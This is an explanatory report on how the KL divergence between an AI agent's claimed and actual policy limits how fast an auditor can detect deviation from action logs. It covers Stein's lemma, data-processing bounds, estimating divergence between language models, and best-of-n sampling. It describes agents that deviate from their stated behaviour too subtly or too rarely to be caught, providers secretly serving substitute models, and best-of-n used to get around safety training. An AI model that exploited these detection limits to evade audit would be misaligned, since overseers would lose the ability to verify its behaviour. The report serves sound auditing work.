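# How the divergence between an AI agent's claimed and actual policy limits how fast deviation can be detected

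## Claimed policy, actual policy and the evidence in a log

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing actions one after another, such as searching a database and then placing an order. Most current agents run on language models and choose partly at random, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. This makes it harder to check whether an agent behaves as its developer says it does. A single action may fit the developer's account and a departure from it almost equally well, so an auditor has to gather evidence over many actions. How many depends on how far the agent's actual behaviour is from the claimed behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory.

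Suppose an agent orders parts for a company from two equally good suppliers, A and B, and says it picks between them at random, with equal chances, for every order. In fact it picks A 51% of the time, independently each time. An auditor who sees one order go to A learns almost nothing, because an agent that picked evenly would also choose A half the time. Seeing 100 orders helps little, since this agent sends 51 or more of them to A with probability 54%, compared with 46% for an agent that picks evenly. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from the same difficulty: two outputs of a language model may differ by chance alone, so comparing them cannot show whether the system has changed.

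A single observation can sometimes prove that an agent has deviated from its stated rule. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, give the example of testing whether a bag holds a black ball, which is certain once one has been drawn. An order to a third supplier, which the agent's stated rule never uses, would be equally conclusive. Deviation is harder to detect when the stated rule allows everything the agent does and only the frequencies are wrong.

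Real models do favour some options over others, often by much more than one percentage point. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that 85% of 200 requested coin flips came back heads. Some models' splits are closer to the one in the supplier example. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Grok 4 Fast split its coin flips 52 to 48 when the request was in Chinese, and GPT 5.1 split them 54 to 46 but was highly skewed in French and Spanish. A model's statement that it chose at random is weak evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that models making this statement mostly still favoured a particular answer. *BiasBusters* (2025) found a similar bias when seven language models chose among functionally equivalent software tools from different providers.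 The models either strongly favoured one provider or favoured the tools that came earlier in the list.

### Policies, actions and logs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation is all the information available to the agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a policy as a map from the agent's whole history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over its next action. The situation includes the language of a request, so one model can be nearly fair in Chinese and skewed in French without changing its policy.

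P(a|s) is the probability that the claimed policy assigns to action a in situation s, and Q(a|s) is the probability that the agent actually takes it. In the supplier example, P is 0.50 for each supplier, while Q is 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B.

A language model is already a policy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

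An action is a string of tokens produced by this loop. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats everything the model writes before its environment responds, including both reasoning and tool call, as one action. The probability of the action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the situation and the tokens before it. If an auditor's record keeps only the order the agent placed and not the reasoning, the probability of that order is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that would have placed it.

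The action log is the complete, unaltered record of the situations an agent faced and the actions it took. For the suppliers, it is just a list of As and Bs.

### False accusations and misses

A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that flags some logs and clears the rest. The false accusation rate, α, is the probability that the test flags an agent that followed P. The miss rate, β, is the probability that it clears an agent that followed Q. The rule "flag the agent if 51 or more of 100 orders go to A" is nearly worthless because its α and β are both 46%.

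Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They thought mathematics can show how to control and minimise both risks, but that the investigator should decide how to balance them. Throughout this report, α is one in a million, about the chance that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row, and β is 5%. Both rates describe how the rule performs over many uses, not the probability that a particular flagged agent really departed from P.

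### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a log is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Working it out is easier than it looks. The probability of a whole log includes factors for how the world responded to each action, such as which request arrived next, but given the same history those factors are identical whichever policy the agent follows, and they cancel. Only the agent's own choices remain. Taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

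L = Σ ln [ Q(aₜ|sₜ) / P(aₜ|sₜ) ], over all actions t in the log.

This log-likelihood ratio is the measure of evidence. It is positive when the logged actions are more probable under Q and negative when they are more probable under P, and each new action simply adds its own term. For an action made of tokens, the term is itself a sum over the tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: at 1 nat the log is e, or about 2.72, times as probable under Q as under P. (Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.)

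Each order to A adds ln(0.51/0.50) = 0.0198 nats, and each order to B subtracts 0.0202. If 100 orders split 51 to 49, as Q predicts, the total is 0.02 nats, and the log is only 2% more probable under Q than under P. A log of 10,000 orders with the same proportions totals 2 nats and is about 7.4 times as probable under Q.

Neyman and Pearson proved that, among all tests with a given false accusation rate, the one that flags an agent when L exceeds a threshold has the lowest miss rate, so no other statistic computed from the same log can do better. Choosing which logs to flag is like packing a knapsack, and *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) makes this comparison exact in a small worked case. Each possible log that the auditor decides to flag adds its probability under P to the false accusation rate and its probability under Q to the detection rate. The auditor therefore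 does best by flagging the logs with the highest ratio of Q to P first, until the false accusation rate reaches its limit.

The proof compares two sets of logs. Let W contain every log whose likelihood ratio is above some number k, and let V be any other set with the same total probability under P. Removing the logs they share leaves two remainders that still have equal probability under P. Every log left in W has a ratio above k, while every log left in V has a ratio of k or less. The remainder of W is therefore at least as probable under Q as the remainder of V, so flagging W catches at least as many departures as flagging V. When the possible logs are discrete, there may be no threshold that gives W a probability of exactly α under P. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, handle this by letting the test decide at random for logs exactly on the threshold.

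For the suppliers, the best test is to count the orders to A. L rises with every order to A and falls with every order to B, so a threshold on L is equivalent to a threshold on that count. The sequence of the orders gives no further information about which of these two policies the agent followed.

### KL divergence: the average evidence per action

How fast does L grow when the agent follows Q? Its average gain per action is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which carries the names of Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

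D(Q||P) = Σ Q(a) ln [ Q(a) / P(a) ], over all possible actions a.

Where the situation varies, one computes this sum for each situation and averages over the situations that the agent meets. For the supplier example,

D(Q||P) = 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.50) ≈ 0.0002 nats.

The two terms nearly cancel. A single order moves L up or down by about 0.02 nats, a hundred times the average gain, which is why the lean is so hard to detect. If the agent picked A 55% of the time, its lean would be five times as large, and the average gain would be 25 times as large, at about 0.005 nats per order.

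KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. Evidence of any difference between them therefore accumulates on average as the log grows, and the log length an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to D(Q||P).

The divergence depends on the order of its arguments, even though it is used as a distance. D(P||Q) averages over the actions of an agent that follows P, and it is the rate at which evidence against Q accumulates in that agent's log. The table gives the divergence in both directions for four versions of the supplier agent. The 85% row uses the coin-flip frequency reported above as if it were exact.

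| Share of orders to A under Q | Evidence from an order to A (nats) | Evidence from an order to B (nats) | D(Q\|\|P) | D(P\|\|Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | +0.0198 | −0.0202 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| 55% | +0.0953 | −0.1054 | 0.00501 | 0.00503 |
| 85% | +0.531 | −1.204 | 0.270 | 0.337 |
| 100% | +0.693 | −∞ | 0.693 | infinite |

The two directions hardly differ when the lean is slight. The last row adapts Polyanskiy and Wu's example of a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. Each order to A in an unbroken run adds 0.693 nats of evidence that the agent always picks A (Q) rather than picking evenly (P), but the auditor never reaches certainty, because an agent that picks evenly could have produced the same run. A single order to B proves that the agent does not always pick A, so the evidence against Q becomes infinite in one step.

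### What the auditor knows

All of this assumes that the auditor knows P exactly. For a language model, the auditor knows it only approximately at best, because the software that serves the model slightly alters its probabilities. Kulynych and Asoodeh ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in a standard research library and in vLLM, a program for serving models at scale. They used the likelihood ratios between the two versions to calculate how far any score of the model's behaviour could have moved. On one safety benchmark, the score could have moved by at most 5 percentage points. The actual shift may well have been smaller, but a bound that loose would not distinguish a 51% lean from an effect of the serving software.

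The log also has to be complete, including the situations. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an audit much like the supplier example, shows what can happen when it is incomplete. Companies that sell access to a named model sometimes serve a cheaper one instead. To catch them, *AgentProv* offers the model several equivalent tools along with a neutral request, and compares how often it picks each tool with how often a trusted reference copy does. P is unknown, so the audit estimates it using 20 request templates and 50 queries per template. With a false accusation rate of 5%, far looser than one in a million, the test told apart all 630 pairs of the 36 models.

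Some providers, however, add hidden instructions to the start of every request. These instructions are part of the situation but are missing from the auditor's record. When the researchers added such instructions to unchanged models, an older test that compares the models' text falsely flagged them in 67% of cases. The researchers' own test did so in 7%, because extra instructions change a model's wording more readily than its choice of tool.

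The last assumption is that the auditor knows Q, which is rarely true in practice. It keeps the theory simple and puts the auditor in the best possible position, so a log that is too short for this auditor is too short for any other. In the supplier example, the assumption matters little if the agent can lean only towards A. The test that counts orders to A takes its threshold from P and α alone, and it is the best test against every such lean, whether 51% or 85%. If the agent might lean towards either supplier, no single test is best against both possibilities. An auditor who doesn't know what form a departure would take needs a broader test and usually a longer log.

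## Stein's lemma: how long a log must be

An auditor who knows both policies can estimate the necessary log length with one division: the evidence needed, divided by the average evidence per action. The theorem behind this is the Chernoff–Stein lemma, or simply Stein's lemma, after the statisticians Herman Chernoff and Charles Stein. Sowers (1989), in *Stein's Lemma*, a short report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, gives the theorem Stein's name but cites a 1952 paper by Chernoff for it. (A different result, about normally distributed variables, has the same name.)

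The standard form of the lemma applies when each hypothesis is a single, fully specified distribution and the observations are independent and identically distributed (Lami, 2025, *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications*). The supplier agent fits this description because it chooses each order independently, with the same probabilities.

Suppose the auditor fixes the miss rate β at any level between 0 and 1 and then picks the test with the lowest possible false accusation rate for a log of n actions. Call that lowest rate αₙ. The lemma states that

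(1/n) ln(1/αₙ) → D(Q||P) as n grows.

In other words, the best false accusation rate falls roughly as exp(−n·D(Q||P)). Setting it equal to the rate the auditor is willing to accept and solving for n gives the working rule:

n ≈ ln(1/α) / D(Q||P).

A false accusation rate of one in a million requires ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. The agent that sends 51% of its orders to supplier A yields 0.0002 nats per order, so by this rule the log must contain about 69,000 orders. At 100 orders a day, that is nearly two years of records.

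The miss rate does not appear in the rule because it affects only a remainder that grows more slowly than n. This remainder can still matter in practice. For the 51% agent, the best test with a 5% miss rate needs a log about 50% longer than the rule's estimate, and the next section explains why.

The required log length depends on the logarithm of α, so a much stricter standard of proof needs only a moderately longer log. Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate the rule with an error rate of 10⁻⁴⁰, which requires 92 nats. That is less than seven times the evidence needed for an error rate of one in a million, although the error rate is smaller by a factor of 10³⁴. Log length is much more sensitive to the divergence. If D(Q||P) falls to a tenth of its value, the log has to be ten times as long.

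### Which direction answers which question

If the auditor instead fixes the false accusation rate, the miss rate can fall as fast as exp(−n·D(P||Q)), with the arguments of the divergence in the opposite order. Sowers points out that exchanging the roles of the two distributions turns one problem into the other.

The switch happens because the auditor's choice of threshold depends on which error rate has to stay below a fixed level. When an agent follows Q, the log-likelihood ratio L tends to end up near n·D(Q||P). An auditor who only has to limit the miss rate can put the threshold just under that value, and will then falsely accuse an agent that follows P only if its L reaches the threshold by chance. When an agent follows P, L tends to end up near −n·D(P||Q). An auditor who only has to limit the false accusation rate can put the threshold just above that value, and will then miss a deviating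 agent only if its L falls below the threshold.

Which error rate we hold fixed hardly matters for slight leans, but it matters more for the agent that sends 85% of its orders to A. For that agent, D(Q||P) is 0.270 nats and D(P||Q) is 0.337. By the rule, it takes about 51 orders to reduce false accusations to one in a million with misses held at a fixed level, and about 41 to reduce misses to one in a million with false accusations held fixed.

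The agent that always picks A has the largest possible gap, with D(Q||P) equal to 0.693 nats, so the rule gives 13.8/0.693, or 20 orders. This is exactly right, because an agent that picks evenly produces 20 As in a row with a probability just under one in a million. D(P||Q), however, is infinite. An auditor who flags every log containing only As never misses this agent, whatever the length of the log.

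D(Q||P) is infinite in the opposite case, when the agent sometimes does something that P rules out. An auditor who flags only logs containing the forbidden action will never accuse an innocent agent, and the log only has to be long enough for the action to appear. If the agent sends one order in 1,000 to a third supplier that P rules out, a log of about 3,000 orders has a 95% chance of containing at least one such order.

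The relevant divergence depends on which error is worse for the auditor. Polyanskiy and Wu give an example from communications, where a false alarm wastes some computation but a missed detection loses a whole packet of data. An auditor who can easily follow up every flag is in a similar position, so D(P||Q) is the relevant rate. An auditor whose flag is effectively a public accusation needs false accusations to be extremely rare and can accept a fixed share of misses. This report assumes the second case, with a false accusation rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 5%, so it uses D(Q||P) to calculate log length from here on. An auditor can also make both error rates shrink exponentially, but each then shrinks more slowly than it could if the other were held fixed.

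### Why the rate can be reached

The first half of the proof gives a test that achieves the rate, and the second shows that no test achieves a faster one. For the first half, Sowers uses essentially the same test as Polyanskiy and Wu.

Write D for D(Q||P), choose a small margin δ, and flag the agent when L is at least n(D − δ).

If the agent follows Q, L is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean D. By the law of large numbers, L/n approaches D as the log grows. The auditor misses the deviation when L/n is below D − δ, so the probability of a miss shrinks to zero and eventually falls below 5%, or any other miss rate the auditor has chosen.

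Now take the false accusations. Every flagged log is at least exp(n(D − δ)) times as probable under Q as under P. Its probability under P is therefore at most exp(−n(D − δ)) times its probability under Q. Add this up over all flagged logs. Their probabilities under Q cannot sum to more than 1, so

α ≤ exp(−n(D − δ)).

With a long enough log, the auditor can make the margin δ as small as they like, which brings the test's rate closer to D.

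The argument about false accusations works for any threshold and any log length. An auditor who flags agents only when L reaches 13.8 nats has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falsely accusing an honest agent. Log length matters because evidence against a deviating agent takes time to accumulate. After 69,000 orders, L averages 13.8 nats for the 51% agent, but it may be noticeably higher or lower in any particular log.

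### Why no test can do better

The second half relies on the data-processing inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu describe as underpinning the whole concept of information. Under this inequality, processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between its two possible sources. Summarising a log, blurring it or discarding part of it therefore cannot make the two policies easier to tell apart.

A test reduces a log of any length to one of two verdicts, flagged or cleared. The KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole logs is the sum of two parts. The first is the divergence between the probabilities the policies give to each verdict. The second is the average divergence that remains between their distributions over logs with the same verdict. Since KL divergence is never negative, the divergence between the verdict distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the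 log distributions.

Both quantities are easy to write down. For n independent actions, the divergence between the logs is n·D(Q||P). An agent that follows Q is flagged with probability 1 − β and cleared with probability β, while for an agent that follows P these probabilities are α and 1 − α. Hence

n·D(Q||P) ≥ (1 − β) ln[(1 − β)/α] + β ln[β/(1 − α)].

With α at one in a million and β at 5%, the first term on the right is 13.08 nats and the second is −0.15, for a total of 12.9 nats. A log in which a deviating agent would accumulate less than 12.9 nats on average is too short for these error rates.

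Unlike the lemma, which holds in the limit of large n, this floor holds without approximation for every n and every test, including tests that decide partly at random. It therefore also applies to a trained classifier, a human expert or another language model that reads the log and gives a verdict.

The table compares the floor with the working rule. The second column gives the supplier agent's lean that would produce each divergence.

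| D(Q\|\|P) per action (nats) | Share of orders to A | Floor: fewest actions for any test | Rule: ln(1/α)/D(Q\|\|P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57% | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| 0.0002 | 51% | 65,000 | 69,000 |
| 0.0001 | 50.7% | 129,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.000001 | 50.07% | 12.9 million | 13.8 million |

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need almost 38 years to fill the last log.

An auditor with a log of a given length can also use the inequality to calculate a limit on how reliable a verdict can be. Ten thousand orders from the 51% agent carry 2 nats on average. If the auditor insists on a miss rate of 5%, the inequality implies a false accusation rate of at least 10%. The best test has a false accusation rate of about 36%, so the inequality rules out rates below 10% but doesn't show that a test can achieve 10%.

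The floor becomes weak when the auditor tolerates many misses. At a miss rate of 50% it drops to 6.2 nats, less than half of the 13.8 that the rule requires. At 99.9%, the floor would allow the false accusation rate to fall a thousand times as fast as it does under Stein's lemma. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that such a tolerant auditor cannot do that much better.

The proof follows from a short inequality that *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* calls the change of measure lemma. Choose any amount of evidence b. Among flagged logs with L no greater than b, each is at least e⁻ᵇ times as probable under P as under Q. Summing over these logs alone gives

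α ≥ e⁻ᵇ × [(1 − β) − probability under Q that L exceeds b].

We set b at n(D + δ), slightly above the typical value. As n grows, the probability in the bracket goes to zero by the law of large numbers, which leaves α ≥ (1 − β)·exp(−n(D + δ)), apart from a correction that also vanishes. An auditor who accepts a miss rate of 99.9% lowers this bound by a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the log is, but the exponential rate stays the same.

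### When actions depend on one another

Real agents rarely make the same independent choice again and again. What an agent does next usually depends on what it has already done and seen. The chain rule for KL divergence extends the theory to this case:

D(log under Q || log under P) = Σ E_Q[ D(Q(·|sₜ) || P(·|sₜ)) ], over all actions t in the log.

Here E_Q is an average over the situations that an agent following Q would reach. Each step contributes the average divergence between the two policies' probabilities for the next action in the current situation, and these contributions add up to the divergence of the whole log. The world's responses cancel, as they do in the likelihood ratio.

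Suppose a different supplier agent claims to pick evenly and independently, but after an even first choice it repeats its previous choice 51% of the time. Over a long log it sends about half of its orders to each supplier, so counting the orders to A does not reveal the deviation. Given the order before, however, every order after the first has a probability of 0.51 for one supplier and 0.49 for the other, so each adds 0.0002 nats of divergence on average, as in the original example. The best test counts repetitions and, by the rule, needs the same 69,000 or so orders. Calculating the divergence for each order separately would give zero, even though the whole log contains as much evidence as that of the agent that leans towards A.

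The data-processing floor also holds for dependent actions, without any new assumption, when the sum from the chain rule replaces n·D(Q||P). If this sum is below 12.9 nats, the log is too short, however complicated the agent's behaviour is.

The working rule also assumes that evidence accumulates at a stable rate per action, so that a log twice as long holds about twice as much. This must be true of nearly every log an agent following Q might produce, not just of their average. In Sowers's general form of the condition, L/n must approach a constant as the log grows. Polyanskiy and Wu note that this happens when the process is stationary and ergodic under both policies. Stationary means that the probability of any pattern of events does not depend on when one starts watching. Ergodic means, roughly, that a single sufficiently long log shows the long-run averages of the whole process. The rate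 in Stein's lemma is then the limit of the whole log's divergence divided by n.

An agent that makes a lasting choice at the start breaks the condition. Suppose it flips a coin before its first order, then follows P forever if the coin lands heads and sends 55% of its orders to A forever if it lands tails. The average evidence is then about 0.0025 nats per order, half the figure for an agent that always sends 55% of its orders to A. The rule would give a log of about 5,500 orders, but no log of any length brings the miss rate much below 50%, because in half of all cases the agent behaves exactly like an innocent one.

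The divergence per action can also change over time, because a developer may update the model behind an agent or the agent may start to receive different kinds of task. An auditor can then still add up the expected evidence step by step, but cannot extrapolate from the divergence over the first thousand actions to the next million.

### Divergence between language models

For an agent that runs on a language model, the chain rule also applies within each action. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) state in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the divergence between two models' responses is the sum, over every position in the text, of the average divergence between their next-token probabilities.

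Confusing divergence per token with divergence per response can make an estimate hundreds of times too large or too small. Suppose two models differ by 0.002 nats per token on average and a typical response has 500 tokens, so the divergence per response is 1 nat. Under the rule, an auditor needs 13.8 nats, which is about 14 responses or 6,900 tokens. An auditor who mistook the per-token figure for the per-response figure would ask for 6,900 responses.

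The per-response figure also assumes that the log holds the whole response. If the log keeps only the final tool call and drops the reasoning before it, the data-processing inequality applies again. The divergence between the tool calls can be much smaller than that between the full responses, but never larger.

Researchers estimate the divergence between two language models by sampling responses from one of them and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each response. An exact calculation would require summing over every text the models could write. If the samples come from Q, the average is L/n, the auditor's evidence per response.

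The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy enough to come out negative, although the true divergence cannot be. For the 51% supplier agent, each order moves L by a hundred times the average gain, so the estimate is still negative about 16% of the time after 10,000 orders. Estimating the divergence to within about 10% takes about a million orders, far more than detecting the lean requires.

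Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random calculation with its exact average. They still sample responses, but at each position they compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary, regardless of which token was sampled next. They then add up these divergences along the response. The estimate is still correct on average, its variance is never higher than that of the simple method, and it cannot be negative. It takes little extra computation, because a language model already computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

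The test of the method used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reference model was a version already trained on film reviews. The new model was that version trained further to write positive reviews, using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses. The new model received the opening words of 512 reviews and wrote 4,000 continuations of each. Its divergence from the reference was 6.76 nats per response. With one sample per prompt, the simple estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the improved one 0.11, so the variance fell by about half.

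Another popular estimator did much worse in the experiment, giving 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It adds a correction to each sample that guarantees a non-negative result and, in theory, averages out to zero. The correction contains the ratio of the reference model's probability to the new model's probability. That ratio is enormous for the negative reviews that the reference model writes readily and the new model rarely writes, so the few that appear among the samples strongly affect the estimate.

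In an audit, 6.76 nats per response is a very large divergence. If a company claimed to run the reference model but ran the retrained one, an auditor who had both models could expect the necessary 13.8 nats from about two responses. One response would fall short even of the 12.9-nat floor. The supplier agent needs tens of thousands of orders, both because its policy changed less and because each order contains less text. A film review has many tokens, each of which adds evidence, while a choice between two suppliers can never provide much. The 6.76 nats is also an average over prompts, so an auditor whose log holds mostly requests on which the two models behave alike would need a longer log.

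A better estimate of the divergence does not let an auditor detect deviation sooner. For the supplier agent, the Rao–Blackwellised method gives exactly 0.0002 nats from a single order, because both sets of probabilities are known. The auditor can use this value to calculate how long the log must be, but still has to examine the agent's actual actions, which are noisy, to identify which policy produced them.

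When developers train a model towards some goal, they often limit this divergence by subtracting from the model's reward a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model has largely kept its existing capabilities. The penalty also makes the retrained model harder to tell from the original, because it directly limits the average evidence per response.

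### A worked case: best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The software draws several responses to the same request, scores them with a reward function, and returns the one with the highest score. Developers use it to improve answers, and others have used it to get around a model's safety training. Because n stands for the length of the log in this section, k is the number of responses drawn. The claimed policy P is to return a single ordinary response, and the actual policy Q is to return the best of k.

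Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence per response is at most

ln k − (k − 1)/k nats.

The formula comes from ranking all of the model's possible responses by reward. Drawing an ordinary response is equivalent to drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning the response at that point in the ranking, where u = 1 is the best. Drawing the best of k responses is equivalent to drawing k numbers and using the largest. The largest of k uniform numbers has density k·uᵏ⁻¹, while a single one has density 1, so the log-likelihood ratio is ln k + (k − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the largest number is −1/k, so the average log-likelihood ratio, which is the divergence, is ln k − (k − 1)/k. The response is a function of u, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between the two response distributions cannot be larger than this.

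With four candidates, a response at the top of the ranking adds ln 4 = 1.39 nats of evidence that the software is selecting. A response in the middle, at u = 0.5, subtracts 0.69 nats. The average gain is at most 0.64 nats per response. Because the true divergence cannot exceed the formula's value, dividing 12.9 nats by that value gives a lower bound on the number of responses any test needs.

| Candidates per response (k) | D(Q\|\|P) at most (nats per response) | Fewest responses for any test |
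|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 21 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3 |

When the best of k responses is chosen, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of k. Even choosing the best of 1,000 produces a smaller divergence than the retraining of GPT-2 did in Amini and colleagues' experiment. The effect on quality can still be large. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of k responses can beat an ordinary one with a probability of up to k/(k + 1), which is 80% for four responses.

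The formula is nearly exact when every individual response is improbable, as is usual for long texts, though earlier papers had treated it as exact in general. Beirami and colleagues prove that, for k candidates, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2k(k − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the gap for 16 candidates is less than 0.0005 nats.

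The formula can badly overestimate the divergence for short actions. Suppose that for each order the supplier agent draws ten times from two equally likely options, A and B, and picks A if it appears at least once. It then picks B only when all ten draws are B, which happens once in 1,024 orders on average. The formula gives 1.40 nats per order, but the true divergence is 0.69, because divergence from an even choice between two options cannot exceed ln 2. An auditor who relied on the formula would plan for a log of 10 orders when the rule requires about 20.

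## When the inverse-divergence rule misleads

An auditor needs a log of about 102,000 orders to detect the agent that sends 51% of its orders to supplier A, but the working rule gives 69,000. The data-processing floor of 65,000 orders is still a valid minimum, but a log that exceeds it may be too short. For this agent, the shortfall is modest and comes from chance variation in the evidence. If an agent departs from its claimed policy only through rare actions, the rule can underestimate the required log length by an arbitrarily large factor, because the KL divergence then depends on events that a log of the suggested length will probably not contain.

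### Evidence varies from log to log

About half of the 51% agent's logs of 69,000 orders contain less than the average 13.8 nats of evidence, so an auditor who uses that average as the threshold for flagging agents misses this one about half the time. The threshold is stricter than necessary because it was derived from an upper limit on the false accusation rate. Lowering it to 11.2 nats still keeps that rate at one in a million, but the auditor misses the agent 31% of the time.

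For slight departures, the variance of L is about 2D per action. When q is close to p, ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p, whose mean square under P is Σ(q − p)²/p. This sum is the chi-square divergence, which Polyanskiy and Wu show is about twice the KL divergence for small departures. For the 51% agent, the chi-square divergence is 0.0004 and the KL divergence is 0.0002.

Over a long log, L is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is approximately normally distributed. Its mean is about −nD if the agent follows P and nD if the agent follows Q, and its standard deviation is about √(2nD) in both cases. Write z_α for the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. This is 4.75 for one in a million, and z_β is 1.64 for 5%. The threshold has to lie z_α standard deviations above the honest agent's mean and z_β below the deviating agent's.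 The means are 2nD apart, so 2nD must equal (z_α + z_β)√(2nD), which gives

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / (2D).

With the error rates used here, this is 20.5/D, while the rule gives 13.8/D. For the 51% agent, it is about 102,000 orders. The auditor then flags any log with more than about 51,760 orders to A. On average, an honest agent sends 51,000 orders to A and the 51% agent sends 52,020, each with a standard deviation of 160.

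The number of orders needed now depends on the miss rate. The auditor needs about 125,000 orders to miss the 51% agent only 1% of the time, and 226,000 to make misses as rare as false accusations. At a miss rate of 50%, about 56,000 orders are enough, so the rule can also overestimate the number needed. The correction shrinks as the allowed false accusation rate falls, as Stein's lemma implies, but only slowly. With a 5% miss rate, the auditor needs 48% more orders than the rule gives at a false accusation rate of one in a million, and still 21% more at 10⁻⁴⁰.

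The corrected formula relies on each action adding only a little evidence, so that the variance of the evidence per action is close to 2D under both the claimed policy P and the actual policy Q. For the agent that sends 85% of its orders to A, 2D is 0.54, but the variance per order is 0.75 under P and 0.38 under Q. An exact binomial calculation shows that detection requires about 70 logged orders. The corrected formula gives 76, and the inverse-divergence rule gives 51.

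### Rare actions can inflate the divergence

Suppose the claimed policy P splits orders evenly between suppliers A and B, except for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of using a third supplier, C. The agent actually sends one order in 1,000 to C. Each order to C adds 223 nats of evidence of deviation, and every other order subtracts 0.001. The average is 0.22 nats per order, so by the rule, a log of 62 orders should be enough to detect the deviation.

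A log of 62 orders has only a 6% chance of containing an order to C. A log without one is slightly more probable under P than under Q, so no test can detect the deviation from it. As with the forbidden supplier in the previous section, the auditor needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing C. If P gave C a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the divergence would be about ten times as large and the rule would give about 6 orders, but the auditor would still need about 3,000.

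The data-processing inequality also holds with the two policies exchanged, and Polyanskiy and Wu state it in both directions. The second version is

n·D(P||Q) ≥ (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] + α ln[α/(1 − β)],

and its right-hand side is 3.0 nats at the error rates used here. D(P||Q) is only 0.001 nats for the agent that uses C, because an agent following P practically never produces the order that carries all the evidence. The exchanged floor is therefore about 3,000 orders, which is the right answer. For the 51% agent it is 15,000, well below the 65,000 from the original version. An auditor should calculate both and take the larger.

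Sometimes both floors are far below the actual wait. Suppose P also sends one order in 1,000 to a fourth supplier, which the deviating agent uses with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Both divergences are now 0.22 nats, and the floors are 58 and 14 orders, but the auditor still has to wait about 3,000 orders for C to appear.

### Total variation and Hellinger divergence

Two other measures of difference stay finite in all these cases. The first, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |p − q| over all actions and lies between 0 and 1. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the smallest α + β an auditor can achieve is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole logs.

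The total variation distance for a single action does not determine how long a log the auditor needs. The distance is 0.01 per order both for the 51% agent and for an agent that claims to split its orders evenly between A and B but sends 1% of them to a supplier that P rules out. Over 100 orders, it grows to 0.08 for the first agent and 0.63 for the second.

Hellinger divergence does carry over from actions to logs. It is

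h²(P,Q) = Σ(√p − √q)² = 2 − 2Σ√(pq),

and it ranges from 0 to 2. The square roots limit the influence of rare actions. An action with probability 0.001 under Q and less under P adds at most 0.001 to h², however small its probability under P. For independent actions the sum Σ√(pq) multiplies, so the value of 1 − h²/2 for a log of n actions is the single-action value raised to the power n. Combining this with inequalities between Hellinger divergence and total variation gives

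½(1 − h²/2)²ⁿ ≤ smallest possible α + β ≤ (1 − h²/2)ⁿ.

The total error is therefore large while n is far below 1/h² and small once n is several times 1/h². The sample complexity is the smallest number of observations with which some test meets given error rates. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) describes it as well known that this number is of order 1/h² when the two error rates must add up to less than a constant such as 10%. The 51% agent has an h² of 0.0001, and the agent that sends 1% of its orders to a forbidden supplier has an h² of 0.01. To bring the total error down to 10%, an auditor needs about 27,000 orders from the first agent (2.7 times 1/h²) and about 230 from the second (2.3 times 1/h²).

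For slight departures, h² is about half of D, so an auditor learns much the same thing from either measure. In general, D is at least h², but it has no upper limit for a given h².

The relation between the two measures also yields the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. D is at least −2 ln(1 − h²/2), and substituting this into the lower bound on total error gives, for every test,

α + β ≥ 1 − √(1 − exp(−nD)) ≥ ½ exp(−nD).

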